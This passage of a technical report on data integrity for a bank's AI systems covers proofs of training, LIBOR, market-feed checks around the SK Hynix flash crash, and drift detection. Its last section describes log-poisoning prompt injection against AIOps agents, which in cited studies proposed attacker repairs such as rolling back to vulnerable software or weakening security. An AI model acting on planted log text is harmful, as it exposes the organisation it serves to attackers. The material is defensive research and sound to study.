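Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows the work. They ran the same jobs with and without it on a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Training models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters was 10 to 13% slower with the protection, almost entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt what they sent each other. Running a finished 229-billion-parameter model on four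 or eight GPUs was only about 1.5 to 3% slower, although poorly configured software could raise the slowdown to 30 or 40%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They tested speed, not security, and used only one server. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how developers build models, left attestation of training across several machines to future work.

The protection also has gaps that depend on the chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 chips don't encrypt their own memory or the direct links between them. The newer Blackwell chips do, but according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can't yet verify the software and routing tables that the cloud company uses to connect them.

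Physical access is a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers led by Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that sign Intel's attestations. A dishonest operator with such a key could forge an attestation for software that never ran. Protected hardware therefore gives good assurance against tampering by a remote intruder or an ordinary employee of the cloud company, but weaker assurance against tampering by someone who can open the server.

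### Proving which data trained a model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A bank can use one to prove that it trained a model on a particular dataset. It first publishes a commitment to the dataset and another to the model. A commitment hides the contents but prevents the bank from changing them later. The bank then proves that running a stated training method on the committed dataset produces the committed model.

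The closest match for the example bank's credit model is *ZKBoost*, by Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at JPMorgan. They prove that a model was trained correctly with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. Their proof starts from the finished trees and checks that every branch was the best choice given the data, which takes less computation than repeating the training inside the proof. They had to replace XGBoost's usual arithmetic, which can round differently on different computers. The replacement changed the model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

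The proof was tested on data about 30,001 credit card customers. The bank and the auditor have to stay connected throughout, so the bank would need to repeat the whole proof for each auditor. The bank would also have to prove that the committed dataset is the one the bureau signed. Otherwise it could alter the data before committing to it and still give a valid proof of training on the altered version.

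Proofs of neural network training take far longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which proves each training step of an image model. At Kaizen's reported speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger language models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. If the bank used 1,000 incident files, one at a time, to fine-tune a model of the largest size tested in that paper, the proofs and commitments would take about nine days.

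Proofs that require less computation omit some guarantees. Liang and colleagues' system proves how well a finished model scores on an auditor's questions, but they warn against treating the result as a guarantee of provenance. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an authorized dataset but doesn't prove the training steps.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that gives up some certainty to make checking practical. It records a small fingerprint of the model at each training step and repeats a random sample of steps to see whether the results match. If it repeats 1% of steps and the fingerprints reveal nothing, a single step on undeclared data has a 99% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that every such step escapes is 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500.

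The practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't reverse-engineer or imitate this program. Cryptographers broke the first published designs for hiding keys in this way within a few years, so a bank should treat reliance on this assumption as a serious weakness.

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Evidence about the training data |
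|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion parameters | 10–13% slower | Hashes, if the approved program reports them |
| Fingerprints and repeated steps (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Whether the trainer used a given record |
| Full proof for decision trees (Melissaris and colleagues) | 200 trees | 22–38 minutes and 61 gigabytes of messages for 100 trees on the credit card data | The model came from the committed dataset |
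| Full proof for a neural network (Kaizen) | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | Each step followed from the committed data |
| Proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds to prove and 554 to commit, per step on one example | Each update was calculated correctly |
| Link to a dataset (*ZKPROV*) | 8 billion parameters | 0.8 seconds | The model is tied to an authorized dataset |
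| Proof of test results (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, added up from tests of separate parts | None |

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes. For now, the example bank can reasonably use hashes, logs and attestations for all its models, adding protected hardware when it trains on someone else's machines. A full proof might be worth trying on the credit model if an auditor needs to check the training without seeing the customers' data.

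Even a perfect proof of training wouldn't rule out data poisoning. If someone hid 250 poisoned documents in the dataset before the developer committed to it, the proof would correctly show that the model learned from them.

### LIBOR and the signed false value

For decades, banks used LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, to set the interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of large banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. A data company discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the submissions and averaged the rest.

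In June 2012 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million for misconduct that included manipulating its submissions. The regulator found that traders had asked the employees who submitted the bank's dollar rates at least 173 times for figures that would help their trading positions. During the financial crisis, Barclays also submitted low rates to avoid looking short of money. Regulators fined several other banks over similar conduct.

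These submissions were authentic because they came from the banks' authorized staff and nobody altered them on the way. If the banks had signed every rate and entered it in a public log, the signatures and hashes would have been valid. Investigators relied heavily on the traders' messages, which showed why the submitters chose those figures.

Even small changes mattered. With 16 banks on the panel, the published rate was the average of the middle eight rates. If one of those eight banks raised its rate by 0.04 percentage points and stayed in the middle group, the published rate rose by 0.005 points. On a three-month contract covering $10 billion, that increase is worth about $125,000.

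The criminal cases were less clear-cut. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders, Tom Hayes (LIBOR) and Carlo Palombo (Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro). The trial judges had in effect told the juries that a submission influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be a genuine answer. The Supreme Court held that this was a question of fact for the jury. It did not find that the submissions had been honest, and said there was enough evidence for a properly directed jury to convict. The decision left the regulators' findings against the banks in place.

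The dispute arose partly because banks submitted opinions for LIBOR, and a bank could honestly have given any of several rates. The example bank's data also includes opinions with this weakness, such as a surveyor's valuation of a house or a trader's estimate of what a rarely sold bond is worth. For values like these, the provenance record should include the method, the estimator's name, and whether that person stood to gain from the estimate. Where possible, the bank should use records of actual transactions instead. SONIA, the rate that replaced LIBOR for sterling, is an average that the Bank of England calculates from real overnight loans. To distort it, a bank would have to misreport a loan or make one at an artificial rate, and in either case the other party to the loan would have its own record.

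## Checking live market data before a model acts on it

Hashing each minute of prices lets the example bank prove afterwards what its trading agent read. To prevent a bad order, the bank has to check each price between its arrival and the agent's decision. It can run seven checks, starting with the fastest. The early ones use only the message itself, while the later ones take longer and raise more false alarms because they need other data.

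### Checks on the message

When the bank's program connects to the vendor, each side proves its identity with a certificate, and the two agree on a key that protects the messages that follow. This catches an impostor's server and any message that someone alters on the way. The one-time setup takes milliseconds, and checking each message takes microseconds. Most false alarms come from expired certificates. Exchanges usually send their fastest feeds without this protection, as one stream that the network copies to every subscriber. A bank that takes such a feed directly has to rely on the security of the private line.

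Each message in a feed also has a sequence number, one higher than the last. If message 5,001 follows message 4,999, the program detects that message 5,000 is missing. If that message cancelled an offer to buy at 41.20, the agent's data would wrongly show that it could still sell at that price. A repeated number reveals a message that someone recorded and sent again. Messages sometimes arrive out of order for harmless reasons, so the program waits a few milliseconds before it treats a number as missing and requests the message again.

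An old price can arrive over a working connection with the correct sequence number. The program therefore compares the time the exchange produced the message with the bank's own clock, and rejects any message older than a set limit. This takes almost no computing time, but the two clocks have to agree. If the bank's clock runs 50 milliseconds slow, every message looks 50 milliseconds newer than it is. The bank also has to find out which time the timestamp records, because if a vendor stamps each message with its forwarding time, an hour-old price can look new.

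Age limits raise false alarms when a market is quiet or closed. *APAC Equities*, documentation from the large oracle provider Chainlink, warns that any limit shorter than about an hour would go off every day on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which stops for lunch from 11:30 to 12:30. Chainlink advises its users to check the feed's market status first and apply the age limit only while the market is open. But the status doesn't show when an exchange has halted trading, and it can still read "open" after the company that supplies Chainlink has stopped sending prices.

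### Checks on the price

A range check rejects a price that differs too much from a reference price. It takes less than a microsecond and catches misplaced decimal points, pence read as pounds and share splits that the vendor did not adjust for. The example bank's rule rejects any price more than 10% away from the last one it accepted. Four trades, each 9% below the one before, would take the price down by 31% without breaking this rule. After a genuine jump of 15%, the rule would also keep rejecting correct prices because it would still be comparing them with the old one. The program therefore needs a way to accept a new price level, such as confirmation from another source.

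A price range that suits busy hours causes many interruptions when few people are trading. The Korea Exchange, South Korea's main stock exchange, halts trading in a share for two minutes when its price moves too far, and collects orders during the halt. On 14 September 2026 it opened an evening session, which triggered 1,637 of these halts in four hours, compared with 400 in that day's regular session, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut*. Average price swings were smaller in the evening than during the day, so small orders in thinly traded shares probably caused most of the halts.

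A minimum-volume check accepts a price only after enough shares have traded near it. This catches prices that come from tiny orders, but it delays accepting a price, perhaps by a fraction of a second for a large company's shares and several hours for shares that rarely trade.

The program can also compare the price with those from other vendors or exchanges and use the median. This catches a fault at one vendor. However, the program has to wait for the slower sources, and in a fast market, prices from working sources differ because some are a few milliseconds behind. A tolerance that allows for this will also let small errors through.

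Finally, the prices of different instruments can limit one another. A future on a share index is a contract on the index's value at a later date. Its price F and the index S should satisfy

S = F × e^(−dT)

where T is the time to settlement in years and d is an annual rate that combines interest and dividends. If d is 4% and settlement is three months away, the future should be about 1% above the index. The derivatives platform trade[XYZ] uses this relation to estimate share indices when the stock market is closed. As a check, it can catch an error that every vendor has copied from the same exchange. It needs two live prices and an up-to-date value of d, and it raises false alarms whenever the relation changes for a real reason, such as an unexpected dividend.

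False alarms add up across checks. If each of the seven checks wrongly rejects one sound message in 10,000, together they can wrongly reject up to seven in 10,000.

### One share of SK Hynix

At 08:00 on 28 July 2026, Nextrade, a smaller competitor of the Korea Exchange, opened its pre-market session, and one share of the chip maker SK Hynix traded for 1.272 million won. That was 29.96% below the previous close of 1.816 million won, just inside the 30% limit on a day's fall.

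On trade[XYZ], people could bet on the share through a perpetual future, a contract that follows the share's dollar price and never expires. They could take positions worth up to ten times their deposit. If losses use up most of the deposit, the system automatically closes, or liquidates, the position. An oracle relayed Nextrade's price to the platform. Nexus Mutual's *xyz:SKHYNIX Flash Crash on Hyperliquid*, an incident report from a firm that offers cover against such losses, says the platform's oracle price fell by 15.6% about four seconds after the opening. Liquidations began about three seconds later.

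Nexus Mutual counted 960 liquidated accounts, whose owners lost $17.3 million on positions worth $57.4 million. Herald Business gives a total of 80 billion won ($55.2 million), while Galaxy Research, part of a digital-asset investment company, cites estimates of up to $80 million. The share price returned to about 1.7 million won within roughly two minutes. The platform promised to reimburse the liquidated traders but called this a one-time decision.

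Someone really had sold a share at that price, and Nextrade and the data providers had reported it correctly. Checks on the connection, sequence number and timestamp would have found nothing wrong. A range check set to the 30% daily limit would also have accepted the price.

A high enough volume threshold would have stopped the error. 서울신문's *SK하이닉스 단 11주로 시장 왜곡… 프리마켓發 ‘가짜 하한가’* (2026) reported that Nextrade's first SK Hynix trade on 6 August was again almost 30% below the previous close, this time for 11 shares. A minimum of two or even ten shares would have stopped only the first error. With a minimum of 100 million won (about $68,000), the program would have rejected both.

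A higher threshold also makes deliberate manipulation more expensive, but perhaps not expensive enough. To reach 100 million won at the July price, someone would have had to sell 79 shares. If strangers bought them, the seller would have lost about 43 million won ($29,000) relative to the previous close, which is little compared with $57 million of liquidated positions. 서울신문's report on the August trade quotes an economist who wanted investigators to determine whether such trades were mistakes or manipulation. Nextrade attributed some of them to errors in handling orders.

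The second error caused only about $230,000 of liquidations, according to 金融界's *1股SK海力士触发6000万美元爆仓后，韩国Nextrade紧急叫停盘前极限价格下单* (2026). An analyst quoted there explained that the first error had already wiped out most of the heavily leveraged positions. The smaller loss is therefore not evidence that the platform's checks had improved.

### What an average would have done

A time-weighted average price weights each price by how long it lasted. A false price that lasts d seconds in a w-second window therefore shifts the average by d/w times the price's error.

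Just before 08:00, the contract's reference price was $1,131.40. A false price of $868.17, 23.3% lower, then replaced it for about two minutes. A 30-second or one-minute average would have fallen by the full 23.3%, a five-minute average by 9.3%, and a ten-minute average by 4.7%. A trader who had borrowed the maximum would lose the whole deposit after a fall of 10%, and the platform closes positions before that point. Of these four windows, only ten minutes would have given such a trader much chance of keeping the position open.

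A ten-minute average takes ten minutes to fully reflect a real price change, so a trading agent that relied on it would keep buying at an outdated price during a crash. An average is better suited to deciding when to liquidate a customer's position than to pricing an order.

Felix, which runs a similar platform, slows price changes in another way, described in its *Single-Ticker Equities*. It updates the price it uses for liquidations every 2.5 seconds and lets each update change that price by at most 1%. A fall of 23.3% would take 27 updates, or a little over a minute. The false price lasted two minutes, so it would still have had its full effect. A safeguard may have kept the false price in place for that long. Until September, Nextrade halted trading in a share for two minutes after a sudden move, as 김 explains in *NXT, 프리마켓 '1주 상한가' 막는다…9월 14일 정적 VI 도입*.

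Averaging the price over a short period works better against manipulation that lasts only a few seconds. The betting site Polymarket used to settle its five-minute bitcoin contracts on the price at a single moment. Researchers from Stanford and Singapore Management University found 821 accounts that earned $8.2 million in periods when someone appeared to have pushed the price with large last-second orders on the exchange Binance. They could not prove that the same people placed both the orders and the bets. Хакер's *Трейдеры «выкачивают» миллионы из Polymarket* (2026) reports that Polymarket announced a change in August to a 30-second average for these contracts and a 60-second average for longer ones. A manipulator now has to hold the price for longer, which costs more. A volume threshold would not have helped, because the orders were already large.

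### What a median would have done

The data providers were all reading the same Nextrade trade, so a median of several would have been $868. Galaxy Research therefore concludes that more oracles would not have prevented the liquidations.

The platform already used the median of three values to decide when to liquidate. The first was the oracle price. The second added to that price a 150-second moving average of the gap between it and the contract's own price. The third came only from the contract's orders and trades. A false oracle price therefore entered two of the three.

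Three seconds after a jump, a 150-second moving average reflects only about 2% of it. Leaving aside the platform's other price limits, the three values would have been about $868, $873 and $1,131, with a median of $873. The median worked as designed, but two of the three values came from the same source.

Galaxy Research says the platform's protections absorbed about 11 percentage points of a 30% error. But it measures the 30% from the previous Seoul close and the fall in the liquidation price from the contract's own price, which had already dropped below that close overnight. Measured from the contract's price, the oracle's value was 23% lower and the liquidation price was 18.7% lower, so the protections absorbed only 4 or 5 points.

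### When the other prices are out of date

Comparing Nextrade's price with the Korea Exchange's would have been difficult because the main exchange did not open until 09:00 and its last price, from the previous afternoon, was more than 16 hours old. A rule that rejected Nextrade's trade and used the old close would have prevented the liquidations, but it would have valued the share almost 7% above the 1.7 million won at which it was trading two minutes later. SK Hynix did fall that day, closing 14.65% lower. A median that includes old prices can override a live price even when the live price is right.

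Two other live or recent prices could have helped. One was the contract's own price before the opening, which was about 1.66 million won at the exchange rate implied by the oracle, within 3% of the price after the recovery. Overnight traders had already anticipated most of the real fall. But a platform that values a contract by its own price is using its customers' orders to judge those same orders, and someone could place orders to move the price.

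The other was the price of SK Hynix receipts traded in the United States, each representing one-tenth of a share. Earlier in July they had cost about 25.6% more than the equivalent shares in Seoul, according to a news report carried by Euronext. If that premium still held just before the error, the false price would have raised it to about 64%. A check that allowed the premium to move by 20 points would have caught this error but missed one of 5%, which would have raised the premium by only about 7 points.

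Both companies have since changed their rules. 김's *넥스트레이드, 프리마켓 상·하한가 주문 한시적 금지* reported that Nextrade temporarily banned pre-market orders at the daily price limits from 12 August. Since 14 September, Nextrade has also collected orders for two minutes before trading a share at a price 10% or more away from its reference price. A week before the error, trade[XYZ]'s *Korea* still listed the 08:00 session as a source of outside prices. The platform now uses its own contract prices until 09:01. This avoids the thinnest session, but its customers depend on the platform's own market for another hour.

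### Why a median withstands some false sources

Suppose five vendors send the example bank a share price. Three send 41.18, 41.20 and 41.21, but the other two misplace a decimal point and send 4.12. The average is 26.37, which no vendor sent. The median is 41.18, one of the three prices without the decimal error.

Taking the median works whenever fewer than half of the sources are false. Suppose two of five sources are false. The median could be lower than every sound price only if it and the two prices below it were all false, which would require three false sources. The same argument rules out a median above every sound price. The median therefore stays between the lowest and highest sound prices, however wrong the false prices are. With three false sources, the median could take any value.

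The benefit depends on the sources failing independently. If each of the five is wrong 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, at least three will be wrong together about once in 100,000 readings. If all five copy one exchange and that exchange is wrong 1% of the time, the median is also wrong 1% of the time.

A single fault can disrupt both a data feed and its backup. Exchanges such as Nasdaq send the same messages twice, as an A feed and a B feed, so that a subscriber who misses a message on one can get it from the other. On 15 October 2026, a network fault at Nasdaq's facility in Carteret, New Jersey, disrupted both feeds from that site and caused intermittent gaps in data from all of Nasdaq's US share markets, as Biswas (2026) reported for Reuters. Nasdaq told its clients to switch to feeds from Chicago and request the data they had missed.

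The A and B feeds protect against the loss of one line, but not against a fault at the facility, which can affect both. The Chicago feeds were unaffected, so they would protect a bank against a failure of the site. But they still come from Nasdaq and would carry any false price on its market, so they would not protect against an event like the SK Hynix trade.

The example bank's inventory already lists each source's producer and seller. For live feeds, it should also list the building, network and conversion software each source relies on. If three of five sources share any one of these, a fault there can determine the median. The bank should test this dependence by switching off a shared component and counting how many sources disappear.

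The Nasdaq fault left gaps in the data, which a program can detect from the sequence numbers. If the program doesn't report the gaps, a model that keeps reading the last price may treat a broken feed as a calm market. The bank should therefore give the trading agent a separate field for the age and status of each price.

### Prices that drift slowly

A range check on single prices can't catch an error that grows by a hundredth of a per cent at a time. To find slow drift, the bank can compare the vendor's price with an independent one and add up the differences. It can't run this test on the price alone, because share prices drift even when the data is correct.

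Every minute, a program calculates the gap between the two prices. It subtracts the usual gap and divides by the gap's usual standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. This gives a number x, which averages zero if nothing is wrong. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test then updates two totals, both starting from zero:

U_t = max(0, U_(t−1) + x_t − k)

L_t = max(0, L_(t−1) − x_t − k)

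U grows if the vendor's price stays too high, and L grows if it stays too low. The program subtracts a small allowance, k, from each total at every update so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. It raises an alarm when either total exceeds the threshold h.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, both measured in standard deviations, the standard tables for the two-sided test give these averages:

| Shift in the average gap | Readings until an alarm | Time at one reading per minute |
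|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| 0.25 | 139 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 0.5 | 38 | 38 minutes |
| 1 | 10.4 | About 10 minutes |

A shift of 1 adds an average of 0.5 to one of the totals at each reading, so that total takes about ten readings to reach 5. A shift of 0.5 only cancels out the allowance, so the total reaches the threshold only by chance. The test is weak for a shift of 0.25, which makes alarms only about three times as frequent as when nothing is wrong.

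Siegmund's approximation lets the bank estimate the effect of other settings. For one of the two totals, the average number of readings is about

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. If Δ is zero, the answer is b². With h = 5 and no shift, the formula gives 938 readings for each total, or 469 with both running, close to the 465 in the table. Raising h to 6 lengthens the time between false alarms to nearly 1,290 readings, while a shift of 1 takes about 12 readings to detect instead of 10. For the example bank this would be a good trade, since it would reduce false alarms from about one per trading day to one every two or three days.

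These figures assume that the readings are independent and normally distributed. Differences between real price feeds tend to last for several minutes and are occasionally very large, so false alarms would be more frequent than the figures suggest. The bank should set the threshold by replaying several months of reliable data, then add small artificial shifts to see how long detection takes.

If the bank recalculates the usual gap every night from the latest data, an error that grows slowly enough will become part of it. It is safer to keep a fixed figure for the gap and have someone approve each change.

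### Errors that satisfy every equation

A consistency check can miss false data if someone changes several readings together. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed this for power grids. Grid operators estimate the state of a grid, such as the voltages at its nodes, from more meter readings than they need, and they use the extra readings to find faulty meters.

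They used a standard linear model of a grid:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of readings, e is ordinary measurement error, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then examines the residual z − Hx̂, the difference between the readings and the values calculated from the estimate. A large residual suggests a faulty meter.

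Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of changes to the unknowns. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the old residual, so the readings fit together as well as before even though the estimate is wrong by c. The attacker has to know H and be able to change the right combination of meters, which may be difficult in a power grid. In finance, many of the equations are common knowledge, and a single vendor may supply all the readings.

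Exchange rates are a simple example. If one euro costs $1.10 and one dollar costs 150 yen, one euro should cost 165 yen. Suppose a faulty feed raises the euro to $1.122, an error of 2%. The program multiplies 1.122 by 150, gets 168.3 instead of 165, and raises an alarm. But if the feed also raises the euro's price in yen by 2%, to 168.3, the three rates are consistent and the program raises no alarm.

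A consistency check can fail even without an attacker. Some vendors calculate the euro's price in yen by multiplying the other two rates, so the three always agree, even if one of those two is wrong. The bank should therefore ask which of its prices are observed and which are calculated, and leave the calculated ones out of its consistency checks.

An independent measurement adds a reading that the error hasn't affected. If the bank gets the euro's dollar price from a second source and sees 1.10, it knows something is wrong but needs more evidence to tell which source is at fault. A second source for the dollar's price in yen would not help, because the false readings leave that rate at 150. In the model, a new reading adds a row h to H, and the error c still goes undetected if h multiplied by c is zero.

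The bank therefore needs as many trustworthy readings as there are unknowns, and the readings together must determine every unknown. Three currencies have two unknown exchange rates, so two trustworthy rates are enough to check the third. For a portfolio of 500 shares, the bank would need hundreds of independent prices, so it might reasonably check only the shares in which the agent can take large positions.

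### When to hold, fall back or stop

If a price fails a check, the example bank can hold, fall back to another source, or stop trading. It has to choose the conditions for each response in advance, since an agent that acts within milliseconds can't wait for people to decide.

Holding is appropriate when a single price for one share looks wrong. The agent cancels its outstanding orders in that share and sends no new ones until a later price passes the check or a time limit expires. If those orders stayed open, another trader could accept one at an outdated price. The program should tell the agent that it is withholding the price, instead of repeating the last good one without a label.

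A short hold usually costs much less than a bad trade. Suppose a hold costs an average of £20 in lost profit, and acting on a false price would cost £30,000. Holding is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 1,500 is real. If stopping the whole agent costs £5,000, stopping it on a single alarm is worthwhile only if more than one such alarm in six is real. The bank should therefore accept many false alarms from a check that leads to a hold, but very few from one that stops the whole agent.

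A backup source must pass the same checks and not share the fault. During the Nasdaq disruption, this meant switching to Chicago rather than from the A feed to the B feed. The backup may be slower or cover fewer shares, so the agent should have a lower trading limit while using it. The bank should also wait for several minutes of sound data before switching back, because an intermittent fault could otherwise make the program switch every few seconds.

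A fallback to an internal price needs a time limit. Under its current rules, trade[XYZ] switches Korean shares to internal pricing after 15 seconds without outside data. In a thin market, small orders could move the internal price, and that price becomes less reliable the longer the outside feed is missing. For the example bank, an internal estimate may be good enough to value a position for a few minutes, but not to justify a new trade.

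The agent should stop if no independent source is left, if many unrelated shares fail the checks at the same time, or if its record of its own holdings disagrees with the broker's. Many simultaneous failures suggest a fault in the feed or in the checking program. An error in the holdings record matters even if every price is right. The simulated agent, for example, kept selling shares it no longer owned. After a stop, the agent cancels all its orders, and a named person decides whether to sell anything and when to restart. Stopping doesn't remove the risk from positions the agent already holds, so that person needs a way to trade without the failed feed.

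Market openings need separate rules. Chainlink recommends wider tolerances or smaller positions during the first minutes of a session, and warns against liquidations based only on the change since the previous close. The example bank could bar its agent from trading until a session has been open for five minutes and two independent sources agree. On 28 July, this rule would have stopped the agent from trading SK Hynix until after 09:00, when the Korea Exchange opened. The agent would have missed an hour of genuine trading during a real fall, but it would also have avoided selling at 1.272 million won.

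## Checking the system logs that AI tools read

The example bank's inventory lists no check between its system logs and the operations assistant, although outsiders can write part of those logs. Anyone who can reach the bank's website can therefore add text to the logs that the assistant reads.

### How outsiders' text gets into the logs

When somebody requests a web page, the server usually logs the page's address, the browser's name and the page the visitor came from. The visitor's software supplies all three and can put any text in them. A failed upload often leaves the file name in the log also. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that cloud companies record such values word for word. They are right to do so, because an investigator needs to know exactly what an intruder typed.

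Triggering errors is the easiest way to insert text into logs, since programs log more detail when something goes wrong. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) sent 120 faulty requests to a test version of a social network, and text from those requests ended up in 29 records.

Logs can also mislead an AI tool by accident. If a customer tries to upload a screenshot called "gateway timeout.png" and the upload fails, the file name goes into the log. An assistant that searches the logs for gateway timeouts will then mistake the file name for one.

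An attacker could deliberately plant false information in the logs that an AI assistant reads. For example, the attacker could send a bank's website several hundred faulty requests, each containing an invented explanation of the errors and a suggested repair. The errors set off an alert, an engineer asks the assistant for the cause, and the assistant retrieves the log lines containing the explanation. It may then attribute the errors to the payment gateway's software, which is working properly, and propose replacing it with an older version that has a known security hole. If the engineer accepts the proposal, the bank becomes vulnerable to the attacker. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that some tools can apply fixes automatically, without waiting for an engineer.

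### Operations agents that believed a false explanation

Pasquini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on three applications from AIOpsLab, a set of test environments for AI in IT operations (AIOps): the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They used two agent designs, each on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker had no login and knew nothing about the agent. In each test, the attacker had one of three goals: to make the agent add an untrusted source of software, go back to a vulnerable version of a program, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

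The agents proposed or carried out the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 runs, even though the applications had no fault to repair. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Among the applications, the rate was lowest for the hotel site, at 82%. That site recorded outsiders' text only as part of web addresses, where the encoding garbled it. A language model judged whether the attack succeeded in each run, and the researchers checked 20 runs by hand and found no mistakes.

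When the researchers planted text that openly ordered the agent to ignore its instructions, the attack never worked, and the agent reported the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. The text that succeeded gave no such orders and read like a clue to the fault. This also helped it get past software that looks for planted instructions. Two of the three detectors tested caught none of it, and the third caught 15%. None of them wrongly flagged a clean line, so a bank that checked only the false positive rate would have thought they worked very well.

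The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer who verified those details might then trust the diagnosis too.

### Security summaries that left out the attack

An intruder may want an assistant to recommend doing nothing. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave artificial log entries to GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and asked it to label an entry as harmless or malicious, summarize it, or recommend a response. They tested each task with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, the lowest being no defence. Each of the 48 conditions included 120 malicious entries.

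The first three columns of figures show how often the most effective kind of planted text worked. The last column shows the average success rate over all four kinds and all three tasks.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 27% |
| Prompt marks log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17% |
| The same, plus a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13% |
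| Marked fields, plus a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 12% |

Against the most effective attack text, the keyword filter did at least as well as the fixed choice of answers, allowing for a margin of error of 7 to 9 points on the main rates. The fixed choice of answers did best on average, but the averages include attacks that a competent attacker wouldn't use, because two of the four kinds of text almost never worked.

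Summaries suffered most because the model had to decide what to leave out. With no defence, the most effective text led the model to omit the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act. It never made the model explicitly call a malicious entry harmless, so a program that searched the summaries for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The entries were artificial and the model had no tools, so the results don't show what an agent would do with such entries on a real network.

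GPT-4o-mini is also well behind current models. *LogJack* (2026) tested eight models from seven providers, with text planted in five kinds of cloud log. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but with 160 trials per model in each condition, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. That zero also excludes cases where the text only influenced the agent's behaviour, which is closer to how Pasquini and colleagues' attack worked. The formatting of the logs defeated every filter on incoming text that the study tested, including those from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

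A better model therefore helps, but the example bank shouldn't assume its own assistant would pass. It should test the assistant with false explanations as well as false commands.

### Keeping outsiders' text away from the assistant

Since detectors miss so much planted text, it is safer to find out which fields outsiders can write to and keep their contents from the assistant. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that does this, and the example bank could do the same.

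First, on a test copy of its website, the bank puts a harmless marker word into every form, address and other field that a visitor can fill in. It then searches all its logs, metrics and traces for the word. (A trace records the path of one request through the bank's programs.) Outsiders can write to any field in these records where the marker turns up. The researchers' program needed 84 templates to cover the fields it found for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop.

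Next, the bank records the origin of each field. In the log line for a failed login, for example, the time and error code come from the bank's server, and the username comes from the visitor. The record should also include the version of the program that wrote the line, because an update can add new fields, and the bank then has to repeat the search.

Finally, a program between the logs and the assistant replaces each value that came from an outsider with a label such as "User 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the assistant can still see that one username caused 400 errors. Engineers can still read the original values.

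With this defence in place, none of the attacks worked. To test whether the defence hindered normal repairs, the researchers gave an agent 12 ordinary repair tasks, three times each, with no attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it.

That difference is too small to mean anything, but the test could easily have missed a real drop in the agent's success rate. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time, with or without the defence, so those tasks could not show a drop. All 12 involved either a wrongly set port or an unregistered database user, and an agent can diagnose both without reading what a visitor typed. Other faults do depend on that text. If the payment program crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe, the agent will see only that User 12 and User 57 had errors, and an engineer will have to look at the names.

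The defence also fails if the search misses a field or if a log has no regular structure for the templates to match. It does not protect the assistant's other inputs, such as the repair guides that several hundred employees can edit.

Pandey and Bhujang's results are a good reason to remove outsiders' text instead of only marking it as untrusted, since 75% of the best attacks on summaries still worked with marking alone. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend a middle option of shortening the text, neutralizing special characters and marking where the text begins and ends. They also recommend that programs group related events using only the fields that the cloud company generates. Their prototype follows only this last rule, and they say it would need the others before production use.

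### Comparing metrics, traces and logs

The assistant can also be wrong about numbers, such as the share of payments that failed. The bank can calculate this share separately from its metrics, traces and logs, and see whether the results agree. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a general test of this kind:

Consistent = 1 if d(φ_m, φ_t, φ_l) ≤ δ, otherwise 0

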